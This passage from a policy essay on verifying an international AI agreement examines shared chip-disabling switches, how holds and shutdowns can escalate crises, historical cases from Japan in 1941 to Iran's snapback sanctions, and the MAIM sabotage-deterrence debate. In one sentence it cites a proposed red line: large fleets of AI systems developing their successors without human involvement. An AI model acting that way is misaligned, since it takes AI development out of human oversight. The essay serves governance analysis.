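Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing the power to disable chips. In one arrangement, a chip runs if any one of several major states signs its licence, so it stops only if all of them refuse. This protects well against abuse, since no government alone could disable a rival's chips. But if one of those states is the suspect, it will keep signing for its own chips. The arrangement could work against a company or a small country that none of the major states will support, but it would be nearly useless between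 the United States and China.

Letting a majority decide makes the switch usable again, but also easier to abuse. Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem for rules built into AI chips, where a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country or try to force a leading country to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to demand a veto. If chips need a majority's approval to keep running and only three blocs vote, any two can make demands of the third by threatening to withhold approval.

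Also, when a licence expires, the suspect's chips stop working, whereas the expiry of a hold releases chips to the suspect. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state which had secretly defeated the controls on its own chips could refuse to approve renewals for everyone else.

Vetoes can prevent some abuses, but states can also abuse them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of using this rule to block updates to the control lists. AI chips change quickly, so a blocked update to an agreement covering them could soon leave important hardware outside the rules.

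Ansari notes that proposals for sharing the power to disable chips still lack a detailed design. For now, the objection therefore seems strong enough to rule out remote disabling as an ordinary response to suspicion. It is weaker against a supervised shutdown, which leaves the host in control of its chips.

Aarne and Petrie reply that governments would seek some form of oversight anyway if they came to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that the United States already controls chip exports heavily. For a country that depends on American chips, a shared switch might be less open to abuse than the United States' freedom to stop deliveries on its own. But a switch can also shut down chips that are already installed, which an export ban leaves running. A country that can make its own chips has even less reason to accept a shared switch.

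The two governments might find it easier to start with joint control over chips that one of them has reported missing, where a mistaken refusal does little harm.

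## How reversible measures can escalate a crisis

Limits on abuse target governments that act in bad faith. An honest government can also start a crisis, because the state whose chips it stops can't know its motives.

### From a limited step to a crisis

Suppose the verifier orders the data centre with 100,000 chips to shut down after the whistleblower's report. The host government then has to interpret the shutdown, much as the verifier had to interpret the power reading. A rival that wanted to cripple the country's AI industry might well start by shutting down its largest site on a legal pretext. Say the host had thought there was a 2% chance of such a plan, and that the probability of a shutdown order in a given year is 5% if the verifier is honest and 100% if it is part of the plan. The order then raises the host's estimate to 29%, which is high enough for many governments to start preparing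 for an attack.

A stricter evidentiary threshold would not necessarily calm the host. There would be fewer orders to misread, but each one would be more alarming. If honest shutdowns were five times rarer, the same order would raise the host's estimate to 67%.

A government that correctly understands a shutdown may still retaliate by cutting off something the verifier needs, either to gain bargaining power or to satisfy its own public. It will choose a field where it is strong, which may have nothing to do with chips. Almost any response could provoke this kind of retaliation, however good the evidence.

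The target may also rush to finish. Suppose a forbidden run uses 40,000 of the 100,000 chips and has 20 days left when a hold on shipments begins. If the operator moves every chip to the run and its speed rises in proportion, it finishes in eight days, just as the schedule in the earlier example first allows a shutdown. An operator rushing this much will probably skip safety tests. A developer with a lawful run also has some reason to hurry if it expects to be stopped by mistake. The gap between steps gives the target time to rush, so graduated responses are more prone to this problem than a single sudden one.

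Of the possible reactions, leaving the agreement depends most on a low threshold. Each false alarm that stops a compliant state's work reduces what the state gains from the agreement, and at some point it may do better outside. With a low threshold, leaders will also often face the awkwardness of lifting a hold without having caught anyone, and their opponents at home can call each retreat a surrender.

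The break-even rule can include these dangers. Let e be the chance that a measure leads to a crisis, multiplied by the harm the crisis would do. A crisis can follow a hold on a guilty state as easily as a hold on an innocent one, so e reduces the benefit B and adds to the cost C. The hold is then worth imposing when

p > (C + e) / (B + C).

With the original values of 9 and 1, and a crisis that does 500 units of harm, a one-in-1,000 chance of escalation raises the threshold from 10% to 15%, and a one-in-100 chance raises it to 60%. The power alarm, at 27%, justifies a hold only if the chance of escalation is below about one in 300. Nobody knows that chance for an AI agreement, but limited measures have escalated before.

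### Japan, 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. American officials, whose codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, were certain of the move but unsure whether Japan would next go south or attack the Soviet Union.

On July 26, 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Japan bought about 80% of its oil there, and two days earlier Roosevelt had said publicly that cutting off the oil would have driven Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies. The freeze was supposed to let him restrict the oil without cutting it off. He told his cabinet that he preferred to slip a noose around Japan's neck and give it an occasional jerk. Japan could still apply for a licence to buy limited amounts of lower-grade fuel, and then for permission to pay with its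 frozen dollars.

A committee whose leading figure was Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, declined to release the dollars Japan needed to pay for oil, so the export licences were useless. By early September, when Roosevelt and his secretary of state took stock, Japan had received no American oil for about a month, and resuming sales would have looked like a retreat.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended this. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argue that officials turned a flexible freeze into an embargo he had not ordered. Waldo Heinrichs doubts that officials could have kept up such a large embargo against Roosevelt's wishes, and thinks Roosevelt wanted to stop Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

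The intention behind the embargo mattered less to Japan's leaders than how much oil they had left. On July 31, 1941, the navy's chief of staff told the emperor that the oil would last two years, or 18 months in a war, so every month of negotiation weakened the fleet. On September 6 Japan's leaders resolved to be ready for war by late October, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December. But on July 2, before the United States froze Japan's assets, they had already approved an advance to the south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The evidence that the embargo hastened the war is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the war.

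A hold on chips would also depend on licensing offices, banks and shipping firms, any of which could turn a partial restriction into a total one. An agreement could guard against this by setting a minimum number of chips that must keep arriving during a hold and having the secretariat count them.

### North Korea, 2002

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and left 8,000 spent fuel rods under international seal. In return it received 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. By 2002 American intelligence agencies had evidence that North Korea was buying equipment to enrich uranium, a separate route to a bomb. An American envoy raised this in Pyongyang that October. The Americans believed that North Korean officials had admitted it during the visit, but North Korea later denied making any such admission.

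In November the consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries starting in December, a step it could easily have reversed. On December 12 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor to replace the lost energy. It broke the seals, expelled the inspectors, and on January 10, 2003, less than two months after the oil decision, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It then extracted enough plutonium from the rods for perhaps five or six weapons, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

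American confidence that North Korea had a uranium programme fell and then recovered. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, possibly by mid-decade. In 2007 a senior intelligence official said agencies had moderate confidence that the programme existed, then explained that they remained highly confident that North Korea had earlier tried to acquire the technology. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

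Selig Harrison, a journalist who had long studied North Korea, argued in 2005 that the US government had presented a worst case as fact. Mitchell Reiss and Robert Gallucci, two former officials who had worked on the 1994 agreement, replied that the evidence of cheating was sound. Hecker accepts that North Korea was pursuing enrichment but still thinks that abandoning the agreement was a grave mistake. His position is the most instructive for AI because the suspicion concerned a plant that was years from producing anything, while the response led to inspectors losing control of material that was nearly ready for use.

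North Korea had other grievances besides the fuel oil. President George W. Bush had named it as part of an "axis of evil" that January and was preparing to invade Iraq. Some American officials also wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it. The case is a poor test of reversibility because some officials on one side hoped the measure would not be reversed.

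### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure called snapback, which could restore UN sanctions without a finding that Iran had broken the deal. A party to the deal could trigger it by complaining to the Security Council of serious non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

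When France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025, they had a strong case on the facts. Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Europeans accused it of violating nearly all its commitments. Iran's defence was mostly legal. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025), Iran argued that the American withdrawal in 2018 had nullified the deal, so the Europeans could no longer invoke it. The Europeans' right to trigger snapback would lapse on October 18, and a deadline like that can push governments to act.

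The 30 days produced a concession. On September 9 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, agreed on an arrangement to restart cooperation. The Europeans thought this was not enough, and the sanctions returned on September 28. Iran then said it would suspend the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. It recalled its ambassadors from the three capitals but said it would stay in the NPT, according to NIAC's *Iran’s Snapback Sanctions*.

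Iran had already suspended cooperation with inspectors in July, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Snapback ended an attempt to restore that cooperation. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned in 1News (2025) that the United States or Israel could use the lack of inspections as a pretext for more strikes. Both countries attacked again in early 2026. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that a memorandum signed on June 14 ended more than three months of war, though in October Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) still described the United States as waging war on Iran.

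Inspectors still can't enter the bombed sites. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council. Iran offers to resume inspections only as part of a wider settlement. In November, members of its parliament debated leaving the NPT, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. Ten days later, the head of the parliament's security committee said the parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

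The sanctions are proving far harder to lift than to impose. Lifting them would require a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could block. Russia and China also deny that the sanctions are in force. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council never agreed on an expert panel to monitor the sanctions, and that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in September. According to RUSI's *Snapback*, the affair deepened a wider crisis of legitimacy in international institutions.

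Letting a measure take effect unless members vote to stop it works well for a hold that ends after 30 days, but snapback applied the same rule to sanctions with no end date.

### Rare earths, 2025

On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to foreign companies that were at least half owned by firms on the list. The department wanted to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries that officials hadn't named. It needed no evidence about what a particular subsidiary had done to apply the rule.

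Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. Under some of the new rules, a foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The next day President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. China's commerce ministry blamed American restrictions introduced since trade talks in Madrid in mid-September. American officials replied that China must have been preparing its controls for much longer and had used the blacklist rule as an excuse. Both accounts could be right, since China may have prepared the controls in advance and waited for a provocation before announcing them.

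Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30. The United States suspended its rule for a year, and China did the same with the controls it had announced in October.

This crisis was easier to reverse than the other three because much of what the two sides gave up had not yet taken effect. The broadest Chinese rules were due to start in December, so few factories had stopped for lack of rare earths and there was little to restore. Both governments also backed down at the same time, so neither had to explain a one-sided retreat. But, as with the H20 chip, the restriction ended in a trade bargain that settled nothing about the conduct behind it. China also kept the licensing rules it had introduced in April for seven other rare earths, and Western governments continued to pay for mines and refineries of their own.

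### What four chosen cases cannot show

This section includes only cases in which limited measures led to something worse, so it can't show how often that happens. Four escalations would be a strong argument against the design if only ten such measures had been tried, but not if 4,000 had. Historians rarely study measures that end without a crisis. For example, seven Chinese companies spent eight months on the US Unverified List in 2022, and no crisis followed.

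The cases are also a poor test of low thresholds, because a doubtful violation was central to only one of them.

| Case | What was in doubt | What would end the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Where its forces would go next | No terms stated in the freeze |
| North Korea | How far enrichment had advanced | Dismantling a programme it denied having |
| Iran | Mainly the Europeans' right to complain | A new Security Council vote, open to veto |
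| Rare earths | What each subsidiary was doing | A political bargain |

We also cannot know what would have happened without these measures. Japan might still have gone to war in 1942, and North Korea might still have left the treaty over something else. None of the four measures began with a fixed end date, had a neutral body to judge the evidence, or required those imposing it to restore what the target had lost. They are good evidence against improvised restrictions, but weaker evidence against a schedule that both sides have accepted in advance.

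### Doing nothing, or sabotage

A government that rejects limited measures as too risky must still either wait, which may let a dangerous run finish, or act in secret. The e in the formula is therefore the difference between the risk of a crisis after a hold and the risk of a crisis if the suspicion goes unanswered. If the two risks are equal, e is zero and the threshold stays at 10%.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect any great power to try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, since whoever built it first could dominate everyone else. Each side would threaten to disable the other's project, with anything from a cyberattack that degrades a training run to a strike on a data centre, and the threat would discourage both from trying to build superintelligence.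 Article XII of the MIRI draft would give a similar threat a legal form.

Critics doubt that such a balance would be stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where the launch that would trigger retaliation is unmistakable. AI advances in small steps, so it's unclear which one should trigger an attack. The attack might also fail or bring retaliation. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

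Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom justify starting a war. He thinks two governments watching each other that closely, each ready to strike on ambiguous signs, could easily be provoked into attacking. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also holds that reliable observation is harder than the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees with much of the diagnosis but considers MAIM unlikely to be effective or stable as it stands.

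Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these complaints are about the AI race rather than MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and agreed escalation ladders, discussions of red lines, and verification would make that temptation less dangerous. They propose one red line in particular, a large fleet of AI systems developing their successors without human involvement. They also think vagueness can deter. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

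Much of this dispute depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. In that case, a state may have only one chance to act, and a 28-day procedure may be too slow. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, uneven across fields, with no single moment at which a strike would be worth the risk. Inspectors would then usually have time for a hold and a proper inquiry.

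*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds a preventive attack more likely from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than from one trying to prevent a rival's. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also see reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over work that looks harmless. But the United States did accept that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a visible explosion in a rival's AI capabilities might have a similar effect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had earlier listed preventive war among the dangers of racing, while leaving room for carefully designed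 deterrence.

A supervised shutdown has a practical advantage over sabotage because meters show the verifier whether the chips are off. After a cyberattack, the attacker has to guess whether it worked and may strike again to be sure. The target can't tell whether the intruder was after one training run or the whole power grid.

Governments don't always use milder options when they have them. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, which opened the way to further diplomatic steps. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Limited measures give a cautious government an alternative to force, but they do little to restrain a government that has already decided to attack.

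### Lowering the risk

With advance notice, the target can explain itself and its armed forces know that an order is coming. Iran used its 30 days to negotiate an inspection arrangement, which is some evidence that notice works. But a violator could use the same time to copy a model. Notice therefore carries little risk for a hold on shipments, since the chips have yet to arrive, but it is dangerous for a shutdown unless inspectors lock the storage first. The verifier could announce a shutdown as it begins and specify what it is not doing, such as changing the readiness of its forces.

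The two sides can also agree beforehand on what each measure means. A treaty might state that a hold does not imply a finding of violation, list the only steps that may follow it, and allow the target one matching hold in reply. This wouldn't rule out retaliation in other fields, but it would give a government that needed to respond a limited way to do so. No such limits existed in October 2025, and the dispute spread from a blacklist to magnets and tariffs in less than two weeks.

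Routine drills would make the stated purpose of a shutdown order more believable. If drills gave an honest shutdown a 50% chance of happening in a given year, an order would raise the host's estimate of the chance of an attack from 2% to only about 4%. Powering down 2,000 chips for a day costs about $96,000 in lost computing, so drills could be frequent. They would occasionally have to include larger sites, or a real shutdown would still look unusual. A state could also disguise the start of an attack as a drill, which is a reason to let the host's own staff cut the power.

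Hotlines help mostly when one side misreads the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the view that diplomatic channels help prevent escalation even when trust is low, and argues that countries should set up communication protocols before they deploy autonomous weapons. Washington and Beijing could use the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026 to ask each other to explain a power reading. But talks don't always prevent escalation. Japanese and American diplomats talked for most of the autumn of 1941, and the Madrid talks took place only two weeks before the blacklist rule. In Pyongyang, a conversation made matters worse because the two sides disagreed about what had been said. A written question about a specific site, in both languages, would make such a disagreement less likely.

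The conditions for lifting a measure should be ones that an innocent state can meet. North Korea could get its oil back only by dismantling a programme that it said didn't exist, and a compliant state would have had no programme to dismantle. A compliant operator that is asked to explain the reading from hall 4 and admit inspectors to it can do both within days. Automatic expiry also protects the leaders who imposed the measure, because they don't have to announce a retreat.

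A simultaneous pause removes the fear of falling behind. If a developer leads its rival by 20 days, a ten-day shutdown of its site alone halves the lead, but shutting down both developers' sites for ten days preserves it. The accuser also gains less from a false accusation if its own chips are shut down too.

Such a pause has serious drawbacks, though. If, in the earlier example, the verifier also loses 5 units by pausing, as much as a compliant state loses from the shutdown, the threshold for adding the shutdown rises from 33% to 67%. The whistleblower's report, at 69%, would barely justify it. Developers in third countries would gain ground on both states, and a violator with a second, hidden site could continue work there while its rival was paused. The two governments would also need to choose sites of comparable value before any suspicion arose, because neither would trust the other's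 choice during a crisis.
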